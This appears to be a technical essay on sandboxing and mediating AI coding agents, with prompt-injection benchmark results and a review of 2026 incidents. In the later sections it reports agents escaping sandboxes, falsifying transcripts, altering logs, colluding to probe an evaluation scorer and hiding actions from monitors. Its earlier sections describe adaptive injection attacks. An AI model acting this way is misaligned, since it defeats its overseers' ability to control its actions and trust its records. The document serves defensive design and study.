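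In Parallax, the agent can still influence how closely the engine examines its later actions, because its own requests count toward a daily limit on one of the checks. In that check, a separate model judges certain actions, by default at most 100 times a day. Once the limit is reached, the engine continues with only the written rules and the classifier, which Fokou argues are safe enough alone. Refusing the actions the model would have judged, or asking the user about them, would be safer but would cause more interruptions.

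### Tests to run at every start

"Requesting a sandbox is not the same as having one," according to OpenParallax's design notes. Before each run, the operator's software can start a small test program inside the sandbox, with the same rights as the agent, and have it attempt things that should fail. The table applies this check to the repair, in a sandbox with no network interface and a single socket to the proxy. The test server is a machine that the operator controls but has left off the list of permitted hosts.

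| Attempt from inside the sandbox | Required result | What a different result would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Read a source file in the repository | Succeeds | The test program or the shared folder doesn't work |
| Read a decoy file in the private key's folder | Fails | The sandbox can reach too many folders |
| Write to the mediator's policy or to a hook | Fails | The agent could change the rules, or plant commands that run later |
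| Connect directly to the test server | Fails, and nothing arrives there | The sandbox has a second way out |
| Look up the test server's address | Fails | Name resolution bypasses the proxy |
| Request the package through the proxy | Succeeds | The proxy is down, so the next test would prove nothing |
| Request the test server through the proxy | Fails, and nothing arrives there | The proxy's list is too broad or didn't load |
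| Request the package while the mediator is stopped | Fails | The system fails open |

The tests that should succeed are as important as those that should fail, because when the network is down, every forbidden connection fails even if nothing is blocking it. The decoy file lets the operator test access to the key's folder without risking the key.

A shell should start the test program, as it will start the agent's scripts. Otherwise the results may show only that one tool has a check. The program also has to run after the sandbox takes effect, since OpenParallax notes that earlier probes would report no sandbox.

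It is safer for software outside the sandbox to judge the results of sandbox tests than for the agent to do so. In OpenParallax, the agent process runs the probes and writes the result to a file, and the documentation's sample code for the engine only logs a warning if the result is bad or missing. The probes run before the first call to the model, so an injection in the current session can't influence them, but a program altered in an earlier session could still report success. Software outside the sandbox can check directly whether a connection reached the test server and whether the policy file has changed. It should treat a missing result as a failure and refuse to start the agent.

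The operator should repeat the relevant tests when the rules change during a run. In the repair, she removes the package registry from the list after the download. One more request to the registry, which should now fail, would confirm that the change took effect before the tests run the package's code.

Start-up tests check only the routes that somebody thought of. While Marchand and colleagues were building their benchmark, models found four unintended escape routes, which the designers then closed. Before adopting a new configuration, an operator can likewise let a capable model search for routes she has missed. Marchand and colleagues ran each container inside a virtual machine, so a model that escaped the container was still isolated from the host. An operator who tries this needs a similar second boundary.

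## Whether the mediator can recognise a harmful request

Even if all these tests pass, the agent can still do harm through requests that the mediator permits, such as the upload at the end of the repair. The mediator therefore has to decide which requests serve the developer.

### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the company had given it permission to write files in its own folder. That folder also contained the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

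Every access check worked as designed. The compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which to use for a particular file. Hardy considers several repairs. The compiler couldn't refuse all files in other folders, because customers had good reasons to name them. A list of sensitive files would have needed an update whenever somebody added such a file. The company added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

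Hardy proposed capabilities as the solution. The customer passes the compiler a reference to the output file, and the compiler holds a separate reference to the statistics file. A customer with no access to the billing file has no reference to it to pass. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally defined freedom from confused deputy attacks in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They relate it to integrity in information flow, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence things it shouldn't.

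An agent is a harder case than the compiler. The compiler wrote statistics in one part of its code and debugging output in another, so a programmer could attach the right reference to each. A language model receives the developer's sentence and an outsider's text in the same input, and both can influence any request it makes. If an injection makes the agent put the test database's password in a pull request, the agent misuses its references to the repository and the pull requests, both of which it holds for good reasons.

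### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and stops the program before a step that would break the policy. He treats a run of the program as a sequence of steps. Write *p*(σ) for the statement that the run σ is acceptable. The monitor's limited knowledge then restricts the policy in three ways:

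1. The monitor sees only the run in progress, so the policy must judge each run on its own. A program satisfies the policy if *p*(σ) holds for every run σ it can produce.
2. The monitor doesn't know what the program will do next. If the steps τ have already broken the policy, no continuation σ may make the run acceptable again: ¬*p*(τ) ⇒ ¬*p*(τσ).
3. The monitor has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. If ¬*p*(σ), then ¬*p*(σ[..*i*]) for some *i*, where σ[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of σ.

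Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens. "No process opens the private key" is a safety property because an attempt to open the key violates the policy, and nothing the process does later can undo the violation. Access control policies in general have this form.

Schneider illustrates the result with a policy that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "has not read" and "has read". In the repair task, this policy would stop the agent from leaking any file over the network, but it would also block the pull request, since the agent has to read the source code first. An operator could limit the rule to the file with the password. The rule would then block the pull request only if the agent had read that file, but an honest agent might also read it while investigating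 the failure.

The developer wants the pull request not to reveal the password, but this isn't a safety property. Whether one value reveals another depends on what the program would have written if the secret had been different, and the monitor has no access to that other run. According to Schneider, monitors said to prevent leaks actually enforce a stricter policy, which may also forbid harmless runs. His result doesn't cover compilers, because they can analyse all the possible runs of a program. TACIT's compiler can therefore restrict information flow in the programs an agent submits, but not in a language model.

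Kairos can hold an effect and decide later whether to release it, which Schneider's monitors can't do. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, analysed what this ability adds. They require that the monitor's output always obeys the policy, and that runs which already obey it keep their meaning. A monitor that can only stop a program can't enforce a policy that a run may violate at first but satisfy later.

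A policy might let an agent upload a commit only if the tests pass before the run ends, whether that happens before or after the upload. A monitor that can only allow or halt has to decide at the upload, so it risks either stopping an agent that would have complied or releasing a commit whose tests never pass. A monitor that can hold the upload can wait for the tests, then send or discard the commit. Ligatti and colleagues prove that monitors able to suppress an action and insert it later can enforce strictly more than safety properties. Such a monitor still sees only one run at a time, so it can't enforce information flow policies exactly either. Holding an effect gives it more evidence, but it must estimate where the data came from.

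### Kairos's decision rule

Hempel and colleagues make this estimate with labels on data. The operator writes a short policy file that lists trusted sources, sensitive data, and the highest sensitivity each outside party may receive, called its clearance. Anything the operator doesn't list counts as untrusted and public. When the agent combines values, the result takes the more cautious trust and sensitivity labels, so combining trusted and untrusted values gives an untrusted result, and combining public and sensitive data gives a sensitive one.

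Kairos can't follow a value through the model, so it keeps two records at the boundary. *T* contains the values the agent has received from trusted sources, which include the policy itself and, if the operator trusts it, the developer's task. *S* contains the sensitive values the agent has received. Nothing the agent writes enters *T*, because otherwise an injected agent could make an address trusted by repeating it.

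For each effect *e*, the monitor then decides as follows:

1. It refuses *e* if an explicit rule forbids it.
2. It releases *e* if both of these conditions hold:

   *D*(*x*, *T*) for every *x* in *G*(*e*)

   ℓ(*e*) ⊑ clr(obj(*e*))

3. Otherwise it defers *e* to a decision oracle, which can be a separate language model or a person.

*G*(*e*) contains the steering values, which determine where an effect goes or what it does, such as the address of a web request or the text of a shell command. *D*(*x*, *T*) means that the value *x* comes from *T*. In the prototype, *x* must match a value in *T*, ignoring capitalisation and spaces. Only steering values have to be trusted, because a legitimate summary of an e-mail, for example, contains text from the e-mail. The second condition compares ℓ(*e*), the highest sensitivity of the data in the effect, with the recipient's clearance.

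For the repair, suppose the operator trusts the developer's task and the project's list of required packages. She marks source code as internal and the test password as critical. Her policy clears the package registry for public data and the developer's repository on the code host for internal data. It also forbids deleting the repository's history.

| Effect | Where the steering values come from | Data in the effect | Decision |
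|---|---|---|---|
| Download a package from the project's list | The policy and the list | Public | Release |
| Download a package named only in an error message | An untrusted message | Public | Defer, while the download waits |
| Save a change to a file that the agent found by searching | An untrusted file listing | Internal | Defer, with the change in staging |
| Upload the repair to the developer's repository | The policy | Internal | Release |
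| Open a pull request that contains the password | The policy | Critical | Defer |
| Upload the repair to an address from a text file | An untrusted file | Internal | Defer |
| Delete the repository's history | Not relevant | Not relevant | Refuse |

The operator could avoid the deferral in the third row by trusting the whole repository, but that would also mean trusting any address an outsider had planted in its files. Trusting only a few files that the developer's team controls is a sensible compromise, though somebody has to choose them for each project.

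Kairos defers the pull request that contains the password, so the oracle could still release it. An operator who never wants the password to leave should write a rule that refuses the request, because the oracle can't override a refusal. The private key is outside the repository, and the agent has no copy to send.

A missed match has different consequences for the two records. If the agent rewrites a trusted address in another form, Kairos defers the request, which delays it. But Kairos releases a request without consulting the oracle if the agent encodes the password before putting it in the pull request. Hempel and colleagues therefore have to assume that the agent doesn't disguise its data. The rule also gives little protection against harmful source code. If only the repository's address counts as steering the upload, Kairos lets through an injected flaw in the repair, and the developer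 has to find it when she reviews the pull request.

The oracle receives the developer's task, the policy, the deferred effects, the events that led to them, and the untrusted text involved, which is marked as data. Kairos describes in words where each value came from, for instance that it came from a certain file and not from the user's message. Hempel and colleagues avoid the bare label "untrusted" because a language model tends to treat it as a verdict. The oracle needs the untrusted text as evidence, so an outsider can write text meant to influence the oracle's decision.

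### Results on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark simulates banking, Slack messaging, travel booking and office work. It has 97 user tasks and 629 injection cases, in which the agent reads an attacker's instruction while working on a task. Hempel and colleagues measured how often the agent carried out the attacker's goal and how many tasks it completed when there was no attack. They ran each configuration once, using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, as the agent.

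Kairos was compared with several types of defence. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's task after untrusted text, and Spotlighting marks such text as data. A detector uses a small classifier to find injected instructions before the agent reads them. Progent uses a language model to turn the task into rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, and revises the rules as the agent works. CaMeL runs a program written in advance and tracks the sources of its data.

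In the table, the number before each slash is the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and the number after it is the percentage of tasks completed without an attack. The last two columns give results on two newer benchmarks.

| Defence | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 / 82.7 | 37.8 / 53.3 | 52.4 / 66.7 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 44.6 / 87.6 | 31.2 / 63.3 | 36.3 / 59.6 |
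| Spotlighting | 49.2 / 81.7 | 27.6 / 55.0 | 46.8 / 59.6 |
| Detector | 9.5 / 40.1 | 0.9 / 0.0 | 15.4 / 47.4 |
| Progent | 11.5 / 78.2 | 1.7 / 6.7 | 7.7 / 63.2 |
| CaMeL | 0.2 / 38.0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Kairos | 2.7 / 85.1 | 1.7 / 51.7 | 8.8 / 65.3 |

On AgentDojo, Kairos stopped most attacks without a visible loss of usefulness. It completed 2.4 percentage points more tasks than the undefended agent, but this is a difference of about two tasks and could be chance in a single run. The percentages are averages over the four simulated settings. No attack on Kairos succeeded in banking or office work, but 7.9% did in travel booking.

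CaMeL let through fewer attacks than Kairos but completed fewer than half as many tasks. Hempel and colleagues rank the defences by the share of tasks completed multiplied by the share of attacks that failed, which gives 82.8 for Kairos, 69.2 for Progent and 37.9 for CaMeL. An operator whose agent handles payments might still prefer CaMeL, because one successful attack could cost her more than many unfinished tasks. The test put Progent at a disadvantage because Progent can request a user's approval for extra permissions, and no user was there to respond.

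Kairos's written policy released 83% of effects without the oracle when there was no attack, and 72% under attack. To measure the oracle's contribution, the researchers tested a strict version that refused every effect the policy would have deferred to the oracle. It stopped attacks about as well as the full system, but completed only 42.7% of tasks. A task usually needs several effects, so refusing even a small share of them causes many tasks to fail. If a task had four effects and the policy released each independently with 83% probability, all four would pass 0.83<sup>4</sup> ≈ 47% of the time.

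In the runs without attacks, the oracle wrongly refused only one effect. The written policy therefore accounts for most of the security here, and the oracle for about half of the usefulness. The oracle doesn't have to be a very strong model. In the banking tasks, replacing a medium-sized oracle with a small one hardly changed the number of successful attacks. But two of the three agents tested completed fewer tasks, because the small oracle refused more legitimate work.

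The adapter between Kairos and the benchmark's simulated tools passed on each tool's name and arguments, and the researchers had specified for each tool which argument named the destination and whether the tool's effect was reversible. A real monitor at the edge of a virtual machine would receive only file operations and web requests, so it might defer more often and judge less accurately. On the other hand, a real operator would write refusal rules, which the researchers left out so that their knowledge of the attacks wouldn't improve the score.

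### Open-ended tasks and adaptive attackers

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo overstates the effectiveness of defences that fix an agent's permissions early. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing some results. Their own benchmark has 60 tasks and 560 injection cases in shopping, daily life and managing code on GitHub. Every task requires replanning, and the average task takes 7.1 steps, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo.

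The AgentDyn tasks also contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a note on a checkout page that the customer must log in first. A defence can score well on AgentDojo by ignoring all instructions in outside text. In the repair, such a defence would ignore the repository's notes on how to run the tests. The detector in the table completed none of the AgentDyn tasks. Progent completed 4 of 60, which Li and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of assigning accurate permissions over a larger set of tools. Hempel and colleagues left out CaMeL because it fixes its program before the task begins.

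Kairos completed 31 of the 60 tasks, one fewer than the undefended agent. Under attack, its completion rate fell to 37.1%, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent. The values in an effect stay untrusted after the oracle releases it, so Kairos also defers the next effect that uses them. Long tasks collect more untrusted text, and each deferral may withhold something that a later step needs. The comparison is less direct than on AgentDojo because only the Kairos figures come from Hempel and colleagues' own runs. The others were published with the benchmark, for an agent based on GPT-4o.

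The attacks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn are fixed texts, so a defence may have learned only to recognise those texts. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with attacks that a language model revises using earlier results. The model receives a ranked list of earlier injections and their success rates, guesses what type of defence is active, and writes a new injection. The benchmark tests it on the defended agent and adds the result to the list. The model isn't told which defence is active or exactly what the user requested.

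With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, five defences stopped nearly all of the fixed attacks, but only Progent still did so against the adaptive attacker. PIGuard, a classifier, blocked every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. In Hempel and colleagues' test on 389 of these cases, Kairos let through 8.8%, close to Progent's 7.7%. The difference is too small to rank the two, especially since the figures come from different research groups.

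Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed much more often when the user tells the agent to follow some text instead of naming an action. The attacks that still got past Kairos followed this pattern. The oracle treated the document's instructions as the developer's own, which is understandable because she had told the agent to follow the document. She can lower this risk by naming the action in her task. The oracle can check a request against "Fix the failing date test in dates.js", but "do what the latest issue says" lets whoever wrote the issue choose the action.

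### Parallax's validator

Parallax checks typed requests, and its validator has four stages:

1. The written policy refuses a request, allows it or sends it on for examination.
2. A set of 37 patterns looks for signs of danger such as disguised commands, while a small classifier looks for injected text. Either can block the request. If the classifier is suspicious but less than 85% confident, it passes the request to the next stage.
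3. A separate language model judges the request. It must repeat a secret string in its answer, and the validator blocks the request if the string is missing, since an injection may then have taken over the answer.
4. A person decides the cases that remain. If nobody answers within five minutes, the validator refuses the request.

Fokou first tried to test this with real agents, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B never proposed a harmful action from his test set, even with the validator off. This suggests that simple attacks work less often on newer models than the success rates for undefended older models imply, although an adaptive attacker might do better. He then sent the harmful requests directly to the validator, as a fully compromised agent could.

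In its default setting, the validator blocked 277 of 280 harmful requests and none of 50 legitimate ones. The three it missed were ambiguous, such as one to delete a temporary file, and the language model had labelled them harmless. In the strict setting, which applies the classifier to every kind of action, the validator blocked all 280 harmful requests but also 18 of the 50 legitimate ones. The classifier caused 14 of these errors. Its training examples were prompt injections, and it misclassified ordinary file contents and e-mails as attacks.

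The strict setting would be impractical. Parallax's sample policy sends four steps of the repair to the validator. If each step had a 36% chance of being wrongly blocked, independently of the others, all four would pass only about 17% of the time (0.64<sup>4</sup>).

Fokou reached the default result, which looks excellent, after earlier versions of the rules had missed some attacks. He added refusals for credential files and system files, along with 17 new patterns, and reported the results of the revised rules. The score therefore partly reflects how well the rules fit these particular cases, and a fresh set of attacks would be a better test. The test also included only 50 legitimate requests. Even if they were a random sample of normal work, finding no errors among them would rule out only true error rates above 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

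Parallax's language model receives only the type and content of one request. This gives an outsider little room to mislead it, but the model can't determine whether the developer wanted a pull request at all. Kairos's oracle, also a language model, receives the task and the history, so it can identify a pull request as part of the repair, but it must also read text that an attacker may have written. For coding, Kairos's choice seems better because so many ordinary development actions look suspicious without the task, though it exposed the oracle to the attacks that persuaded it.

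The Kairos and Fokou experiments didn't test whether an agent could bypass the mediator. Kairos ran without a virtual machine, and Fokou's requests went straight to the validator, so no agent had a chance to avoid either mediator. Parallax's 98.9% success rate also doesn't cover what a script does after the engine starts it.

### Coverage at the boundary and meaning at the tool interface

A check at the tool interface can apply a rule to each field of a pull request, while a monitor at the edge of a virtual machine receives only a POST request. Hempel and colleagues call this difference the semantic gap and concede that their policy can express only a subset of the rules available at the tool interface. The oracle has to infer the missing meaning from the task and the trace. However, the monitor also detects uploads that a script makes without a tool call.

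An attack can also consist of steps that are each legitimate. According to Hempel and colleagues, existing benchmarks contain no such attacks and present every action as a named tool call. These benchmarks therefore can't be used to measure how much of an action's meaning a monitor loses at the boundary, or how much harm a tool check misses.

Hempel and colleagues regard the two positions as complementary. Schneider's analysis supports this for monitors that can only allow or halt. Two such monitors in sequence enforce both policies, so adding a second check can only remove permissions. The same holds for a tool check in front of Kairos, as long as its approval never overrides a refusal at the boundary.

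For the repair, the tool check could approve one pull request to the developer's repository, containing changes to two named source files. It would pass a description of that request to the monitor at the edge of the virtual machine, which would release only a matching upload. If a test script tried to make its own upload, the monitor would block it because no approved request matched. This requires an agent that uses typed tools for its pull requests, so it wouldn't work with every closed-source product.

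Two checks also refuse more legitimate requests than one. If each wrongly refused 5% of them, independently of the other, together they would refuse 1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup> ≈ 9.8%. The operator can lower this rate by giving each check only the decisions it can make reliably. The tool check would compare the repository and the changed files with the task. The boundary monitor would look for known secrets and for uploads that nobody requested, and leave judging the purpose of the change to the developer's review.

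## What is lost when the mediator is bypassed

An operator who has tested every route she can think of still can't rule out a flaw that nobody has found. People who plan for the mediator to fail accept this and try to limit the damage. If a bypass of kind *i* has probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub> in each run and costs *L*<sub>*i*</sub>, the expected loss per run is

*E* = Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> · *L*<sub>*i*</sub>

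An operator can reduce the losses from a bypass without knowing which flaw an agent will find, because they depend largely on her choices, such as what the mediator can reach, how long its tokens work and where it keeps its log. Nobody can measure well how likely a bypass is, since that depends on undiscovered flaws and on the skill of the next model.

In July 2026, agents in a security evaluation at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes through a service that the sandboxes could reach. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published the following month, describes a new architecture that assumes an attacker could take over any single workload, service or computer, even through a previously unknown flaw.

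Planning for failure also has drawbacks, because each added program brings its own flaws and a team that counts on a second boundary may neglect the first. These drawbacks apply mainly to measures that add software. Giving the mediator a narrower token or keeping the private key off the machine adds no software.

What the operator loses depends on how the mediator fails.

| Failure | What the agent gains | What happens to the records | What still limits the harm |
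|---|---|---|---|
| It reaches a resource by another path | That resource | The log has a gap, and later decisions rest on a false history | A second record, and authority that shrinks during the task |
| It takes over the mediator | The mediator's credentials and network reach | New entries may be false | A mediator with few rights, short-lived tokens, and a log on another machine |
| It breaks the isolation layer | Everything on the host, perhaps including the mediator | Any record on the host may be false | A second boundary of a different kind, and a host that holds nothing else of value |

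### A path around the mediator

Suppose the operator once shared a second folder with the virtual machine and forgot about it. The folder contains a copy of the test database's password. The agent reads the password there, and the monitor receives no event.

So far, the password hasn't left the machine. But Kairos uses the trace σ to decide how to handle each effect *e*, and its monitor now has a trace σ′ that lacks this read, so it computes δ(*e*, σ′) instead of δ(*e*, σ). Its record of sensitive values doesn't include the password, so if the agent puts the password in a pull request, the monitor releases the request without consulting the oracle. Schneider's two-state monitor would make the same mistake, because it would still be in the state "has not read". If the operator later searches the log, she will find no record that the password was read and may see no reason to change it.

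A second record, made by a different program at a different point, can reveal such a gap. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, describe one for Linux. Small eBPF programs in the kernel put a mark on the agent's process and pass it on by four rules:

1. A process that a marked process starts is also marked.
2. A file becomes marked when a marked process writes to it, and keeps the mark if someone renames it.
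3. A process becomes marked when it reads a marked file.
4. When a marked process ends, its parent becomes marked.

The fourth rule prevents the agent from hiding its work in a process that runs for only a few milliseconds. It also marks some parent processes that never used their child's results, so the record contains false links.

In a test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same computer later read it. Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent's own software reports, had no entry for the unrelated program. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, across two types of processor and two ways of storing the marks. It slowed a demanding series of process and file operations by 0.2% to 3.5%. Cui and colleagues wrote the test scenario and knew which chain to expect, so the result shows that the rules work as designed,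 but not how well they would catch an agent that tried to avoid them.

Agent-Warden doesn't follow data through network connections, pipes, shared memory or files that a program maps into its memory. Its marks on files disappear when the computer restarts, and can disappear earlier if the computer runs short of memory. Agent-Warden also only observes; blocking forbidden steps is planned for later work.

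The operator can compare its record, *K*, with the mediator's log, *M*, for effects that both can observe:

| Where the effect appears | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| In *K* but not in *M* | The agent went around the mediator, or someone removed an entry from the log |
| In *M* but not in *K* | The log contains a false entry, or the kernel's record has a blind spot |
| In neither | Nothing happened, or both records missed it |

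During the repair, for example, *K* might contain a write to a hook with no matching request in *M*. Agent-Warden doesn't cover network traffic, so for that she could compare the proxy's log with the firewall's.

The comparison is useful only if the agent can't falsify both records in the same way. Cui and colleagues assume that the kernel is trustworthy, and they tested on physical machines. If Agent-Warden ran inside the agent's virtual machine, an agent that took over the guest kernel could stop it or feed it false events. Agent-Warden should therefore send each entry out of the virtual machine immediately.

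### Authority that can only shrink

A second record helps after the fact. The operator can also withdraw some of an agent's rights before a secret arrives, to limit what the agent can do with the secret once it has read it. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* (Cloudflare, August 2026) proposes a mechanism for this called the Trust Ratchet.

A task starts with a fixed ceiling on its rights. The ceiling contains only what an approved template for this kind of task, the person who started it and the agent service all permit, minus whatever the owners of the resources forbid. From then on, rights can only disappear. If *C*<sub>*n*</sub> is the set of permitted actions and *R*(*e*<sub>*n*</sub>) is the set that the policy withdraws after event *e*<sub>*n*</sub>, then

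*C*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = *C*<sub>*n*</sub> \ *R*(*e*<sub>*n*</sub>)

For the repair, *C*<sub>0</sub> might include reading the repository, downloading the package, running the tests and opening a pull request with a title and description. The operator could specify that reading the file with the test password withdraws the download and the free text in the pull request. The steps would be as follows:

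1. The agent requests the file. The mediator fetches it but doesn't hand it over.
2. The mediator announces the new, smaller set of rights to the tool check and the network gate.
3. Each of them stops using the old set, discards remembered decisions, and ends any work or connection that the new set forbids.
4. Each confirms the change. Only then does the agent receive the file.

If a confirmation is missing, the agent never gets the file. Discarding remembered decisions also heeds Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about them.

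The tool check and the network gate enforce the limits separately, so if a bug in the tool check lets a forbidden request through, the network gate should still refuse the connection. Nobody can restore a withdrawn right during the task, even by approving a prompt. The operator has to authorise a new task in a fresh environment, and any protected data moved there keeps its restrictions.

The ratchet reacts only to events the mediator observes, so reading the password in the forgotten folder wouldn't trigger it unless the operator also connected the ratchet to a second record. Both enforcement points also get their instructions from the same control plane, so an agent that took it over could disable both. Silverlock acknowledges this common dependency and requires it to fail closed. He also concedes that a ratchet with coarse rules will block harmless work. The paper describes an architecture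 and contains no measurements, so how often this would happen is unknown.

### A mediator under the agent's control

An agent that takes over the mediator can use everything the mediator has. In the repair, that includes the access token for the code host, the account key for the model provider, connections to three outside services, and any traffic the proxy decrypts. If the mediator runs under the developer's own account, the agent can also use her private key.

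The operator can shorten this list in advance by running the mediator under a separate account with no access to the developer's files. The single-repository token and the component split described earlier shorten it further.

Silverlock recommends issuing a new token for each task and having it expire by the time the task ends. He would also bind the token to a secret key that the mediator holds, so that a copy of the token is useless without the key. This protects against a token that leaks into a log or a test's output. It doesn't help much if the agent controls the mediator, because the agent then controls the key too.

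A short token lifetime has a similar limit. A token that expires after ten minutes is useless to a thief who finds it the next day, whereas a standing key might work for months. But an agent works fast enough to do a great deal in ten minutes, so if it is already inside the mediator, the token's narrow scope matters more than its lifetime. The short lifetime still keeps the agent's control from lasting, provided that a separate service issues the tokens and refuses to renew them past the end of the task.

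The mediator's log becomes unreliable from the moment of the takeover. If the mediator sends each entry to another machine that accepts additions but no changes, the earlier entries survive, and the operator can still find out what happened before the takeover. If the log is on the mediator's own disk, the earlier entries may have been altered or deleted too.

The July incident provides some evidence on this. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. The report describes the falsifications they found as easily noticed trials. Agents also altered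 some logs that they could reach, but the transcripts didn't come from those logs, and the investigators found no successful change to the transcripts' actual source.

Keeping the original record out of the agents' reach therefore seems to have protected existing entries. It didn't guarantee that entries were true when written, which is another reason to compare two records. Silverlock likewise argues that evidence of what an agent did can't rest on the model's account, because the text that misled the model can also influence that account.

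### A broken isolation layer

If the agent escapes from its virtual machine, it reaches the host, which in this case is the developer's laptop. The laptop holds her private key, her other projects and her logged-in browser sessions. The mediator probably runs there too, so the agent may be able to take over the mediator's tokens and local log. After an escape, having left the key's folder out of the virtual machine no longer protects the key.

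The same escape does much less damage on a dedicated host. The operator can put the agent and the mediator on separate machines, as in the two-computer alternative to Guillotine. If she keeps personal files off the agent's machine and erases it after each task, an agent that escapes will find almost nothing there.

She can also add a second boundary. How much it helps depends on whether the two boundaries fail for the same reasons. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each fails in a fraction *p* = 1% of runs. If the failures are independent, both fail in

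0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01% of runs. Now suppose that a fraction β of each boundary's failures has a cause that defeats both at once. The two then fail together in

*P* = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)<sup>2</sup>

of runs, approximately. With β = 0.5, the shared cause contributes 0.5%, while separate failures that happen to coincide add only 0.0025%.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both boundaries fail | In 10,000 runs |
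|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 2 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 11 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 50 |

When the two boundaries share half their failures, adding the second only halves the risk, whereas adding an independent one would divide it by 100. A third boundary with the same weakness would leave the risk at about 0.5%. The operator reduces the risk more by removing the shared weakness than by adding another boundary.

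It is easy to overlook that two boundaries can fail from the same cause. Landlock and seccomp both depend on the host's kernel, so one serious kernel flaw can defeat both. Two proxies from different makers may contain the same library. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that the JavaScript systems Node.js and Bun and the proxy Envoy all use. One administrator's password or one policy file can also control two otherwise separate boundaries.

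The agent's skill is also a common cause of failure, because an agent that can break through one boundary is more likely than average to be able to break through the next. The calculation leaves this out by treating failures as accidents, so the figure that assumes independence is best understood as a lower limit that real systems won't reach. A hypervisor combined with a firewall on separate hardware comes closer to it than two sandboxes on one kernel, because the agent needs a different kind of flaw for each.

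### What OpenAI and METR concluded

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the July incident a "warning shot" and concludes that capable agents can now find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems if safeguards are insufficient. The technical report adds that blocking a workload's direct internet access isn't enough when the workload can reach shared services that have other connections.

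OpenAI also found that it had missed earlier signs. One team had noticed disallowed internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant that was. The company's monitors, which examine a model's written reasoning and its actions, weren't running on the evaluations involved. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It made this estimate in hindsight, and for its review it had tuned a monitor to the kinds of behaviour in the incident.

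In preliminary tests, agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI gives its customers' agents. This setup reduces how often agents attack a boundary, but it doesn't strengthen the boundary itself.

METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. The cooperation is the most worrying finding for a mediation layer, because a mediator that judges each agent separately may not detect when one agent continues another's work.

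The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, focused on the week of 7 to 13 July, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They didn't examine whether OpenAI's planned changes would work.

OpenAI reported changes that address each kind of bypass:

- **Other paths.** High-risk workloads may no longer reach the internet, either directly or through another service. Where they need web content, they use a stored copy. Gateways and separate firewalls enforce this, and workloads can't change their own network limits.
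- **Takeover of a trusted service.** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach.
- **Broken isolation.** Untrusted code from models has to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set at the surrounding cluster of computers.

The company is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and programs that regularly test whether the controls work.

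On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. A week later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of such a training run before continuing it. Before training resumed on 1 October, teams of the company's agents attacked the new boundaries, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes.

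These agents escaped from virtual machines and found hidden ways to communicate through the hardware. According to the statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), they found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. This does not rule out routes that were harder to exploit or that the monitors would have detected, so the monitors were part of the boundary. OpenAI says it used the discoveries to strengthen its defences.

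On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several further weaknesses found in an earlier review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the two groups hadn't verified the fixes. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concluded that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

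### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

Once somebody notices a bypass, the loss depends on how quickly the operator can stop everything the agent has started. In the September incident, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic stop OpenAI had expected didn't occur, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. An agent that takes one step every ten seconds would take 900 steps in that time.

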